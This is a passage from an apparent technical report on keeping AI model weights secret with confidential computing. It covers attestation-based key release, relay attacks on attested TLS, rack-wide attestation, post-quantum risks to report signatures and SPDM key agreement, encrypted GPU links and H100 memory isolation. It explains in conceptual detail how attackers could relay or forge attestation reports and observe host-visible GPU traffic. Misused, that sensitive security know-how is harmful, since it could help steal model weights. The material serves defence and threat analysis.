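The second server is identical except that a technician replaced one of its GPUs last week, and the replacement still has VBIOS 96.00.61.00.01. The new GPU's signatures are valid, Nvidia has revoked none of its certificates, and its measurements match the reference values for that version. The service still refuses to release the key, because the VBIOS is below the minimum version. All eight GPUs have to pass, since the virtual machine would send part of the weights to each one. The technician has to update the VBIOS and restart the server, which then makes a new request with a new nonce.

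A service that checked only signatures and reference values would have released the key to both servers. The older VBIOS fails here because it doesn't support the required mode, but a developer would use the same rule to exclude a version with a known security flaw.

If developers raise the minimum accepted version before updating their servers, any server that restarts can't load the model. If they wait too long, machines running the flawed version can still get the weight key. Raising the minimum doesn't affect a machine that already has the key, so the developer has to restart running machines to make them attest again.

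The policy also assumes that the hardware's attestation reports are accurate. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack. According to Tom's Hardware, it could let a malicious host access SEV-SNP memory and forge attestation reports. Attackers with physical access have other ways to forge reports or steal attestation keys.

### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

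The eight steps above follow the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic. In the paper's version, the virtual machine can send the weight key, encrypted under the release service's master key, along with its report. The service decrypts the key and returns it encrypted for that machine.

The program that receives the weight key is a generic loader that contains no secrets and can load many different models, so its measurement seldom changes. To establish what the measured program does, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the parties to audit its source code and then build it independently, with a process that always produces the same file from the same source. If the results match, nobody has added a hidden function for copying the weights. Without this check, an attacker who took over the build server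 could get a malicious loader onto the approved list, and every later attestation would pass.

Like the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the design allows for accelerators that decrypt the weights themselves. The service could then release the weight key directly to the accelerator. With the H100, the policy has to cover both the CPU and the GPUs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the release service:

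| Place | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Simple; may support attestation already | Someone with an administrator account can change the policy |
| A machine the developer owns | Outside the cloud account | The developer has to build the service, secure its connection and check reports correctly |
| Inside a TEE beside the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build; the TEE may have no permanent storage |

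The first option loses much of its protection if an attacker takes over the developer's cloud administrator account. The attacker could find the encrypted weights in storage, add themselves to the policy, and ask the key service to decrypt the weights, all without breaking the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the third option, because RAND wants the weight key isolated in a TEE. But if a service keeps its keys only in a TEE's memory, an outage could destroy them, so the developer would need to run several copies of the service.

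For a developer below SL4, a separate machine seems the better choice if the team can build and maintain it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every decryption and, for particularly risky models, keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This prevents an attacker from using the service while it is offline, but a failed server can't restart until somebody reconnects the service.

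Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a variation that puts the model in an encrypted container image, the standard package for cloud software. The image remains unreadable until it reaches a TEE that has passed attestation. This works with existing deployment tools, but the decision to release the key is the same.

These are designs and don't show that any particular AI company protects its models this way. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was "researching and building" the technology.

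### Keys inside the drives

The drives that store the encrypted weight files may also have their own encryption. A self-encrypting drive uses an internal key to encrypt everything it writes and decrypt it when the host reads it. If the drive's ordinary firmware handles that key, a flaw in the firmware can expose the key.

OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management) uses Caliptra to manage these keys. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and Caliptra 2.1 implements it. Hardware isolates the keys, which are arranged in layers. In such a hierarchy, upper keys protect lower ones, so destroying an upper key makes all the data that depends on it unreadable. The drive can also attest that it has carried out a secure erase.

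Drive encryption protects the data on stolen, lost or discarded drives. It does little against an attacker who controls the host, because an unlocked drive decrypts whatever the host reads, so the weight files still need to be encrypted with the weight key. Attested erasure is most useful when a developer leaves a cloud provider and wants evidence that its encrypted files are gone, but it covers only the erased drive, and the provider may have a backup elsewhere.

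### When a genuine report comes from the wrong machine

An attestation report can be genuine, recent and correct, and still come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. An attacker can exploit this by relaying another machine's report.

Suppose a release service connects to a server over TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, and will send the weight key through that connection once the server has attested. An attacker who controls the network diverts the connection to an ordinary computer. The service sends a nonce, and the attacker forwards it to a genuine confidential virtual machine, which returns a valid report. The attacker passes the report back, all the checks succeed, and the service sends the weight key to the attacker's computer.

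The defence is to bind the report to the connection by including a value that only the two ends share. In *attested TLS*, the server usually sends its report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) tested seven values that a server could include, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. None of the seven prevented relaying.

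They distinguish three levels of binding. At level 1, the report is tied to the secret from the key agreement, and at level 2 to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake. Level 3 ties it to the keys that encrypt the data, which in this example includes the weight key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the results and the systems that use each method:

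| Value in the report | Used in | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI | None |
| Client's separate attestation nonce | – | None |
| Early exporter (a value computed from the client's first message) | – | 1 |
| Server's public key | – | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry group's example code | None |
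| All three | A draft internet standard | 1 |

Their own improved method reaches level 2. Level 3 is difficult because both sides derive the data keys from the agreed secret and a hash of the handshake messages. If the report is one of those messages, the data keys depend on it, so the report can't include a value derived from those keys.

The attack is easier when the report includes only a nonce, because the attacker just has to forward messages. When the report includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, an attacker must first extract this key from Cocos AI through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes instructions. Sardar and colleagues add that someone else may already have the key if it was supplied to the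 server from outside. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) propose protecting the key with an SVSM, a small security module inside the virtual machine.

The eight-step release resists simple relaying because the service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key in the report. An attacker who forwards the report receives an encrypted weight key that only the genuine virtual machine can decrypt. An attacker who could read the temporary private key from that machine's memory could decrypt it too, but could probably also read the weight key there a moment later. A developer who uses attested TLS for key release should therefore also encrypt the weight key separately.

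Relaying is harder to prevent when customers send confidential prompts over attested TLS, because they normally rely on the connection alone. None of these methods shows where a genuine machine is, and an attacker may own one, so the service also needs a list of approved machines.

### How vendors and standards groups replied

CVE-2026-33697 became public on 26 March 2026. It affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on Intel and AMD hardware, and according to NVD, no patch was available at the time. Sardar and colleagues rate its severity at 7.5 out of 10 and believe it also affects Meta's system.

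They first informed a vendor in October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged the problem that December. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026 and two more, both critical, in August. Edgeless Systems published its own in July. Privasys, another company, archived two affected libraries in September and switched to performing attestation after the handshake. The attestation group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, declared its example code vulnerable on 17 July, and the repository was archived five days later. The draft standard was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July.

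Sardar says in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the attacks, which suggests that reviewing code is not enough for protocols of this kind. Sardar also says that the vendors have acknowledged the attacks, but the timeline that Sardar and colleagues published contains no acknowledgement from Meta.

The SEAT group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's main protocols, is responsible for the standards work. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), summarising a report in The Register, reports that the group is adding formal verification to its work. The group has not chosen a replacement. One July draft, the IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026), collects members' opinions to build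 a consensus.

Sardar favours attesting after the handshake, when the server can include in its report a value derived from the finished connection. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the service and the genuine machine, so the values would differ. Sardar and his colleagues believe this can reach level 3, but their formal analysis was still under way, and he has an interest in the outcome because the proposal is partly his. Attesting before the handshake doesn't solve the problem by itself. Sardar (2025) found that one such scheme didn't even guarantee a fresh report.

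Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies on behalf of Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. He says that the researchers broke one way of combining attestation with a connection, but not the hardware or attestation itself. He recommends attesting a machine first, giving it a secret, and using that secret to set up the connection. He is right about the scope of the finding, since the analysis assumes that the hardware works. But his remedy is secure only if the sender encrypts the secret with a key from inside the attested environment. Otherwise, an attacker can relay the report at that earlier stage and receive the secret.

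Severity scores are a misleading way to compare attested TLS with hardware attacks, because TEE.fail, a hardware attack that Intel and AMD treat as out of scope, has no score. Sardar and colleagues use these scores to conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, since the hardware attacks they list score no more than 5.9.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, a newer design that requires no changes to TLS. TLSLatch attests that the server's public value for the key agreement came from inside the protected virtual machine, and it holds back outgoing traffic until this check succeeds. A relay that used its own value would fail the check. Existing programs and certificates can stay as they are, but the design dates from September 2026 and needs outside review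 before anyone relies on it to protect a weight key.

### Checking a whole rack

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs into one rack, along with 36 CPUs and the switches that connect the GPUs. If each GPU produced 64 measurements, as the H100 does, a release service would have to check 4,608 GPU measurements for a single rack.

Computers can handle that easily, but it is harder to establish that all these parts belong to the same rack. An attacker could replace a GPU, or a switch that carries unencrypted traffic, with a device that captures weights, and answer the attestation request with a report from a genuine part elsewhere. Attackers with physical access have already used reports from other GPUs in a similar way. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution as an unsolved problem for the industry. They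 also mentioned inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

A sound check would start with a list of the rack's expected parts and their identities. The service would send one nonce to all of them and reject missing, duplicated or unexpected devices. Each pair of connected devices would then set up its link keys using the same identities that signed the reports. Without this step, the service could verify that 72 genuine GPUs exist, but not that they are the ones receiving the weights.

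Availability is also harder to maintain across a rack. If each of the 108 GPUs and processors had an independent 0.1% chance of failing the policy at a restart, about one rack restart in ten would fail, even before counting the switches. Operators will be tempted to loosen the policy. Leaving out a failing GPU is safer, provided the remaining ones have enough memory and the service confirms that no link to the excluded GPU carries weights.

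Nertney and Gilson also describe out-of-band attestation, which gathers evidence outside the usual path through the host's software. It could let an operator find outdated devices before a restart and fix them without interrupting the model.

### Current reports are not quantum-resistant

The widely used processors and GPUs with confidential computing do not sign their reports with post-quantum keys. Intel TDX reports use elliptic-curve signatures on P-256. AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 reports use P-384, and AMD's certificates higher in the chain use RSA signatures. Chips that include Caliptra could use ML-DSA instead. A buyer of a newer chip should ask for a sample report and check the algorithm in every certificate, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge a report by breaking any one elliptic-curve or RSA key in the chain.

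Someone with a large quantum computer could take the public attestation key from a machine's certificate and calculate the private key. They would then use an ordinary computer to request the weight key, create their own temporary key pair, and sign a report containing the service's nonce and approved measurements. After forging the GPU reports the same way, they would pass every check in the policy. A list of approved machines would not stop them, because the forged reports would carry the identities of machines on the list. If they calculated a manufacturer's root key instead, they could certify devices that never existed.

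Securing the delivery of the weight key against quantum computers is more urgent than securing the signatures. If the temporary key uses RSA or elliptic curves and no quantum-resistant layer of encryption surrounds the delivery, an attacker could record the encrypted weight key now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the temporary key ("harvest now, decrypt later").

Developers can fix this without new hardware by having the virtual machine create its temporary key pair with ML-KEM in software. The strongest version's public key is 1,568 bytes, and TDX and SEV-SNP reports have room for only 64 bytes of the requester's data, so the report carries a hash of the key instead. The service checks the key against the hash, uses ML-KEM to establish a shared secret with the virtual machine, and encrypts the weight key with that secret. The elliptic-curve signature on the report only has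 to resist forgery at the moment of release.

Once a quantum computer can forge that signature in time, a developer must stop releasing weight keys to this hardware or add a barrier that doesn't depend on it. For example, the service could accept requests only through a private network whose gateways authenticate with ML-DSA. This would confirm which building a request came from, but not what software the machine was running.

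## Encrypting the links between devices

The eight-GPU server from the previous section has passed every check and received the weight key. Its confidential virtual machine has to move a terabyte of decrypted weights into the GPUs, over connections that the host controls and a visitor might tap. PCIe usually connects the processor to the GPUs, NVLink (Nvidia's high-speed connection) connects the GPUs to one another, and a network connects the server to other servers. Nvidia added encryption to these links at different times, so a server can encrypt the weights on one link and send them unencrypted over the next.

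| Link | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin, according to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Driver and GPU encrypt | Driver and GPU encrypt | Link hardware encrypts |
| GPU to GPU | No encryption when several GPUs serve one virtual machine | Link hardware can encrypt | Link hardware encrypts across the rack |
| Server to server | Depends on network cards and software | Depends on network cards and software | Network cards can encrypt |

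### Agreeing on keys with a GPU

Before the virtual machine can encrypt anything for a GPU, the two need a shared secret, and the virtual machine needs evidence that a genuine GPU holds the other copy. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF that also carries devices' attestation reports. The side that opens the exchange is the requester and the other is the responder. On an H100, Gu and colleagues found the requester in Nvidia's driver, inside the virtual machine, and the responder on the GPU System Processor (GSP). A session starts like this:

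1. The two sides settle on a protocol version and a set of algorithms, and the responder sends its certificates.
2. The requester creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key.
3. The responder uses that key to establish a shared secret. It signs the transcript, a record of the exchange so far, and returns the signature with its own half of the key agreement.
4. The requester checks the signature and computes the same secret.
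5. Both sides derive session keys from the secret, and each sends a check value that only a holder of those keys could have computed.

The signature ties the secret to the device's identity. An attacker in the middle who swaps in their own public key changes the transcript, so the signature no longer matches. An attacker who only forwards the messages doesn't learn the secret.

The H100 turns its shared secret into 44 session keys, which Gu and colleagues list by the part of the GPU that uses them:

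| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for applications and drivers | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 |
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from applications (2) and drivers (2), erasure of memory (2) | 6 |

Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. For example, an application's key does not decrypt the driver's commands. But anyone who recovers the shared secret can derive all 44 keys.

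The copy engines encrypt with AES-GCM, a form of AES that adds an authentication tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. Every message needs a number that its key has never used. Each channel through a copy engine keeps a counter for each direction and increases it after every message. If an attacker replays an old message, the receiver's counter no longer matches and the tag check fails. Channels on the same engine share keys, so the design is safe only if no two channels use the same number under one key. Reusing a number would reveal how the two messages differ and could let an attacker forge others.

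### Six paths between the processor and the GPU

As described earlier, the H100 can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so all this traffic passes through staging buffers that the host can read and alter. Gu and colleagues tested how well the encryption covers it. They modified Nvidia's open drivers to log the transfers, triggered memory faults on purpose, and read the shared command buffers from the host as an attacker would. They identified six paths:

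| Path | What it carries | What an attacker on the host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| GSP commands | Instructions to the GPU's resource manager, and its replies | Message headers, memory addresses and positions in the queue |
| GSP memory transfers | Small blocks of data | Rough size, from timing |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | When a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by processor and GPU | SEC2's command queue and completion signals |
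| Memory erasure | Commands to overwrite freed GPU memory | The commands (readable only) and completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, users' data and the programs that process them | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The command path had the clearest flaw. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding information readable, including a table of 129 memory addresses that shows where everything is. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find the table by checking whether each memory page begins with that page's address. This takes about 16 million checks in a virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. The attacker can then watch commands come and go and sometimes infer their type from their length. The attacker could also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the pointers to the next message, but couldn't write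 new commands.

The timing leak is smaller. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. An observer could distinguish large transfers from small ones but could not learn their contents. Gu and colleagues recommend making all transfers take the same amount of time or adding random delays.

SEC2, the GPU's security processor, can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its signals back to the driver travel unprotected. An attacker could change the signal that tells the driver an erasure has finished. If the driver then treated the GPU's memory as cleared when it wasn't, old data might remain there for the next program. Commands sent to SEC2 carry an authentication code, so it should reject altered ones. This check also limits attacks on the unified-memory path, where an attacker could point SEC2 to a false list of commands but could not authenticate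 them.

None of this exposed any weights, and the researchers reported all of it to Nvidia. But weights take the CUDA path, which the researchers could not follow. They replaced the encryption library that Nvidia's software uses with a version that logged each call, and saw the software fetch the keys for the copy engines. This suggests that the software encrypts the weights as intended, but the researchers call their account of how it does so speculation. A buyer could partially test the encryption by loading a fake model made of a recognisable pattern and searching the staging buffers for that pattern from the host.

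### Encrypting inside the PCIe link

With staging buffers, programmers have to decide which data to encrypt. Gu and colleagues attribute the gaps to older software that Nvidia has to update piece by piece. Alternatively, hardware at both ends of the PCIe link can encrypt the data that crosses it. PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) does this with AES-GCM and 256-bit keys. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls which devices the virtual machine admits.

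When the host assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, a trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements over SPDM. It passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which accepts or rejects the GPU. An accepted GPU can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. A bit in each packet marks the packet as trusted, and the unit that controls devices' access to memory blocks all other traffic.

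This removes the staging buffers, along with the copying and software encryption they need. It also requires more trust in the GPU, because an admitted GPU with malicious firmware can read the virtual machine's private memory, not just the data placed in staging buffers. IDE doesn't hide how much data flows or when, and any switch along the way must still be able to read each packet's destination.

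*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents direct access as one of two ways to bring these GPUs into a TEE. It requires the processor and the GPU to support both TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between them to let the encrypted packets through. But according to the release notes for Nvidia's driver 590, which Gu and colleagues cite, both Hopper and Blackwell still supported only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with version 6.19, and its developers plan more. Because a feature described in a white paper may not yet work on the machine, a buyer should ask which method the installed drivers use.

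Vera Rubin moves most of the traffic off PCIe. Its Vera processors and Rubin GPUs communicate over NVLink-C2C, a direct connection between chips. Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives the connection's bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes per second, compared with 256 gigabytes for PCIe, and claims that hardware encrypts the traffic. PCIe remains for other devices, protected by IDE and TDISP. Vera's predecessor, the Grace processor, has no confidential computing, so systems that pair Grace with Blackwell GPUs can't offer equivalent protection. Blackwell customers who want that protection need an Intel or AMD processor.

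### From GPU to GPU

Weights cross NVLink when one GPU passes a copy to another, or when a training run gathers parts of a layer from several GPUs. When a model answers questions, most of the traffic consists of intermediate results, but these can reveal weights too. For example, a step might multiply two inputs by two secret weights and add the results. If an eavesdropper sees that inputs 1 and 2 give 8, and that inputs 3 and 1 give 9, the weights must be 2 and 3. A layer with thousands of inputs takes thousands of observations. Real models have non-linear steps in between, which make the calculation much harder, but those steps weren't designed for security and don't replace encryption.

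On Hopper, NVLink traffic between GPUs in one confidential virtual machine is unencrypted, a configuration Nvidia calls Protected PCIe mode. Nvidia's *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* describes this mode as covering eight GPUs and four switches, without NVLink encryption because encrypting the traffic would reduce speed. The server in the example has to run in this mode. Its release policy can confirm that all eight GPUs are genuine, and attestation covers the switches too, but anyone who can tap the connections between them can read what they exchange. These connections run through a circuit board inside the server, so tapping them is harder than fitting a device into a PCIe slot, but a patient owner of the machine could still try.

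GPUs could encrypt the data they exchange without special link hardware. Gu and colleagues describe a scheme in which every pair of GPUs shares keys. The sender writes encrypted data to a small unprotected part of its own memory, and the receiver copies and decrypts it. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs, which is manageable, but the GPUs would have to encrypt and decrypt constantly while they work.

Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink itself. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, they run at close to the speed of the unencrypted link. Software support came later than the hardware. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list confidential computing on the B200 only for a single GPU. One customer later wrote in the thread that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption, but nobody there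 tested whether the encryption was sound.

Nvidia says Vera Rubin extends NVLink encryption to 72 GPUs. StorageReview and VentureBeat report that the rack encrypts every bus, but they repeat Nvidia's announcement without adding independent evidence. Nvidia more specifically lists PCIe, NVLink-C2C and NVLink. It does not name the cipher for NVLink or explain how the GPUs agree on keys. The key agreement method matters because the 72 GPUs form 2,556 pairs.

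Encryption is also more important in a rack than on a single board, because the traffic leaves each tray of GPUs and passes through separate switch trays that a technician can replace while the rack is running. A GPU can send up to 1.8 terabytes per second through these switches, enough to move the example model in about half a second.

Nvidia says the switches do some of the arithmetic themselves, such as adding up results from many GPUs so that each result crosses the network fewer times. A switch can't add numbers that ordinary AES has encrypted, so either it decrypts them first, in which case it must be as trustworthy as a GPU, or the rack doesn't use this shortcut in confidential mode. Buyers should ask Nvidia which is true. The rack is now in production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's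 confidential computing, so outside researchers may soon be able to test the claims.

### From server to server

When a model is spread over several servers, they send intermediate results to each other across the data-centre network, and during training they may send weights as well. The weight key doesn't protect this traffic, because the GPUs are working on decrypted data. Software can encrypt the traffic on any generation of hardware, but at data-centre network speeds doing so would occupy many processor cores, so operators prefer to leave encryption to the network cards.

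Nvidia says its BlueField-3 card can encrypt 400 gigabits per second, and BlueField-4, part of the Rubin platform, can encrypt 800. Rubin's ConnectX-9 cards accelerate two protocols, IPsec, a long-established standard for encrypting network traffic, and PSP, a newer one designed for data centres. Both normally use AES-GCM with 128-bit or 256-bit keys. The cards give each Rubin GPU 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth, enough to transfer a terabyte in about five seconds.

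A network card has to receive data before it can encrypt it, so the card becomes part of the trusted system. Its connection to the GPU needs its own protection, and the release service should check the card's attestation report along with the others. Nvidia includes network cards among the components its attestation service can verify. The operator also has to turn the encryption on and choose 256-bit keys. Even then, an observer can see which machines communicate, when, and how much data they exchange.

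### How ML-KEM works

Quantum computers threaten the key agreement on these links, not the AES-256 encryption that follows. SPDM had no post-quantum algorithms until 2025, long after Nvidia launched the H100, so the H100 as sold relies on an older key agreement method that a quantum computer could break. An attacker who records a whole session could later calculate the temporary private key with a quantum computer, derive all 44 session keys and decrypt the weights.

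This lets the attacker bypass the post-quantum key release described in the previous section. Even if the service delivers the weight key with ML-KEM, the virtual machine sends the weights to each GPU under keys from an older type of key exchange. Recording the encrypted weights takes a terabyte of storage instead of a few kilobytes, but that fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a host that already controls the staging buffers doesn't need to smuggle the data out. Changing the session keys regularly doesn't help either, because SPDM derives each new key from the previous one.

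ML-KEM replaces the vulnerable exchange. Like ML-DSA, it hides a secret behind equations with small errors. In a toy version, all calculations use remainders after division by 97, and the two sides agree on one secret bit:

1. The requester picks a small secret s = 3 and a small error of 1. With the public number A = 37, it computes t = 37 × 3 + 1 = 112, which leaves a remainder of 15. The public key is the pair 37 and 15.
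2. The responder wants to send the bit 1. It picks its own small secret r = 2 and the errors 1 and −1, and computes u = 37 × 2 + 1 = 75.
3. It represents the bit 1 as 48, about half of 97, and hides it in v = 15 × 2 − 1 + 48 = 77. For the bit 0, it would leave out the 48. It sends u and v.
4. The requester computes v − s × u = 77 − 225 = −148, which leaves a remainder of 46. This is close to 48, so the bit is 1. A result close to 0 or 97 would have meant 0.

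The large terms with A cancel, leaving only the bit and a few small errors. An eavesdropper sees 37, 15, 75 and 77 but lacks the secret that makes the terms cancel. In this toy version, they could find it by trying every possible secret. ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version of ML-KEM, uses a secret of 1,024 numbers and takes remainders after division by 3,329. It transfers 256 bits at once, which both sides hash to obtain a 32-byte shared secret.

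The real scheme also guards against an attacker who sends malformed messages to learn about the secret from the replies. The receiver uses the recovered bits to repeat the sender's calculation and compares the result with the message it received. If they differ, it continues with a random-looking key that reveals nothing.

In an SPDM session, ML-KEM changes only steps 2 to 4. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) shows the requester sending a temporary ML-KEM public key and the responder returning the encapsulated secret with its signature on the transcript. The two sides then derive AES keys as before.

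### Post-quantum SPDM and the devices that support it

DMTF published version 1.4 of the protocol in May 2025. It supports all standard versions of ML-KEM for key agreement and of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. A device can store up to eight certificate chains for each signature algorithm, so it can hold both elliptic-curve and ML-DSA certificates during the transition.

In 2024, DMTF called signatures the immediate need and planned to add key agreement once NIST had published guidance for it, but version 1.4 added both at once. Adding signatures first suits devices whose identity keys must last many years, but key agreement is more urgent for keeping weights secret.

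The new version has no hybrid mode, so two devices can't combine an elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM in one session. The case for a hybrid is stronger here than for signatures, because a mathematical breakthrough against ML-KEM would expose every session that relied on it, including sessions recorded earlier. DMTF's choice does keep small devices simpler and fits the NSA's position that combining algorithms is unnecessary.

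Devices without ML-KEM can instead use the sessions that DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines for two sides that already share a symmetric key. These sessions involve no public-key exchange for a quantum computer to attack, but somebody has to install the key in each device safely, which is hard when a cloud provider moves GPUs between customers.

SPDM has broad support from other standards groups. StorageNewsletter's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard* lists the bodies responsible for PCIe, CXL memory connections and NVMe drives among the partners in the post-quantum extension, which also aligns SPDM with the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules. ISO and IEC adopted SPDM as an international standard in February 2026. Finished products that use the post-quantum extension are harder to find. PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform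 management* advertises the company's technology as ready for SPDM 1.4, and open-source SPDM software already includes the post-quantum algorithms. But Nvidia's description of Vera Rubin's confidential computing does not mention ML-KEM.

A device can follow version 1.4 and still use only older algorithms, so a buyer should ask for a log of a real session and check that the two sides chose ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. The virtual machine should also reject weaker algorithms. Nvidia might be able to add ML-KEM to GPUs already in service through an update, because the GSP's firmware comes with the driver.

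Network connections are easier to upgrade, because software sets up the keys and the cards only use them. HyTrust's *Post Quantum Support in the Cryptographic Security Platform Vault for KMIP* describes a key server that already protects its connections against later decryption, provided the client has a recent version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library.

### The cost in bytes

For a session in which only the GPU identifies itself, with a chain of four certificates, the cryptographic material adds up as follows:

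| Part of the handshake | P-384 (bytes) | ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's public key | 96 | 1,568 |
| Responder's half of the key agreement | 96 | 1,568 |
| Signature on the transcript | 96 | 4,627 |
| Keys and signatures in four certificates | 768 | 28,876 |
| Total | 1,056 | 36,639 |

The change adds 35,583 bytes per GPU, or about 285 kilobytes for the whole server. One GPU's extra bytes are roughly one part in 28 million of a terabyte of weights. AES encrypts the weights as before, so their transfer doesn't slow down.

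The extra bytes matter more for small devices. Some servers run SPDM over a slow management connection, and at 400,000 bits per second, sending the extra bytes takes 0.7 seconds. A simple controller may also lack the memory to hold a long certificate chain at once, though SPDM eases this problem by splitting large messages into pieces. For a GPU that spends far longer loading a model, neither the delay nor the memory use is a reason to keep the old algorithms.

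### Whether recorded traffic is worth decrypting

Nobody can measure what these recordings will be worth by the time a quantum computer exists, so the arguments here are reasoning.

The argument for not worrying is that weights lose value quickly. VentureBeat cites Epoch AI research showing that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. If that continued for eight years, the leading models of 2034 would cost about 1,100 times as much to train as those of 2026. Few people would pay for a stolen model that far behind. The first large quantum computers will also be scarce, and their owners will have other recordings to decrypt, such as diplomatic messages. Each GPU's session uses a new temporary key, so recovering the example model would take eight separate attacks.

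The case for worrying is that the traffic could enable harm even after it loses its commercial value. A model that can give real help with building a biological weapon doesn't become harmless because better models exist. Its help might matter less if similar models are freely available or defences have improved by then, but a developer can't count on either. Models also memorise some of their training data, which may include personal details or trade secrets. Old weights could also help an attacker study a newer model that shares their design.

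Users' prompts may stay sensitive longer than any other secret sent over these links. Prompts and answers travel over the same links after the weights have loaded, under keys from the same kind of exchange, so an attacker who wants them doesn't need to have recorded the weights. A patient's medical history or a company's legal strategy can remain sensitive for decades, whatever happens to the model that processed it.

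For an ordinary commercial model on existing H100s, the risk of later decryption alone seems too small to justify replacing the hardware. A developer whose model has dangerous capabilities, or whose customers send long-lived secrets, has good reason to keep H100s out of buildings where an adversary could record their traffic. Buyers of new hardware can choose post-quantum protection without estimating how long the secrets will last, because the overhead of 36 kilobytes per GPU is small compared with the harm from a wrong estimate.

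## Protecting the weights while the model runs

After the eight GPUs decrypt their shares of the model, the weights stay in HBM for as long as the server runs, and the GPUs read them again for every token they generate. The serving software in the confidential virtual machine receives prompts, sends instructions to the GPUs and returns the answers, so it needs the session keys for all eight GPUs the whole time. An attacker can target either the GPUs' memory or the virtual machine.

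### Locking the memory on both sides

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, but encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting pages or swapping one for another. AMD processors therefore keep a reverse map table that records the security attributes of every 4-kilobyte page, such as which virtual machine owns it. The hardware checks this table when any part of the system accesses memory and blocks any access the table does not allow. Intel's TDX uses a different design to stop the hypervisor from altering the virtual machine's memory.

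The GPU relies on access control. Gu and colleagues describe a compute protected region in the H100's memory, which the host cannot read over PCIe. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed this region, the hardware blocks that unit from all memory outside it. A program on the GPU therefore can't write unencrypted weights into an unprotected buffer, by mistake or on purpose. Data leaves through the copy engines, which encrypt it. When the GPU resets, its security processor deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can read it.

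A firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million fields returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 0.02% still returned a value. That 0.02% is the 1,042 undocumented fields mentioned earlier, about one in 320 of the fields that were readable before. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show whether a host could change the GPU's behaviour by writing to one.

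### The weights are unencrypted in HBM

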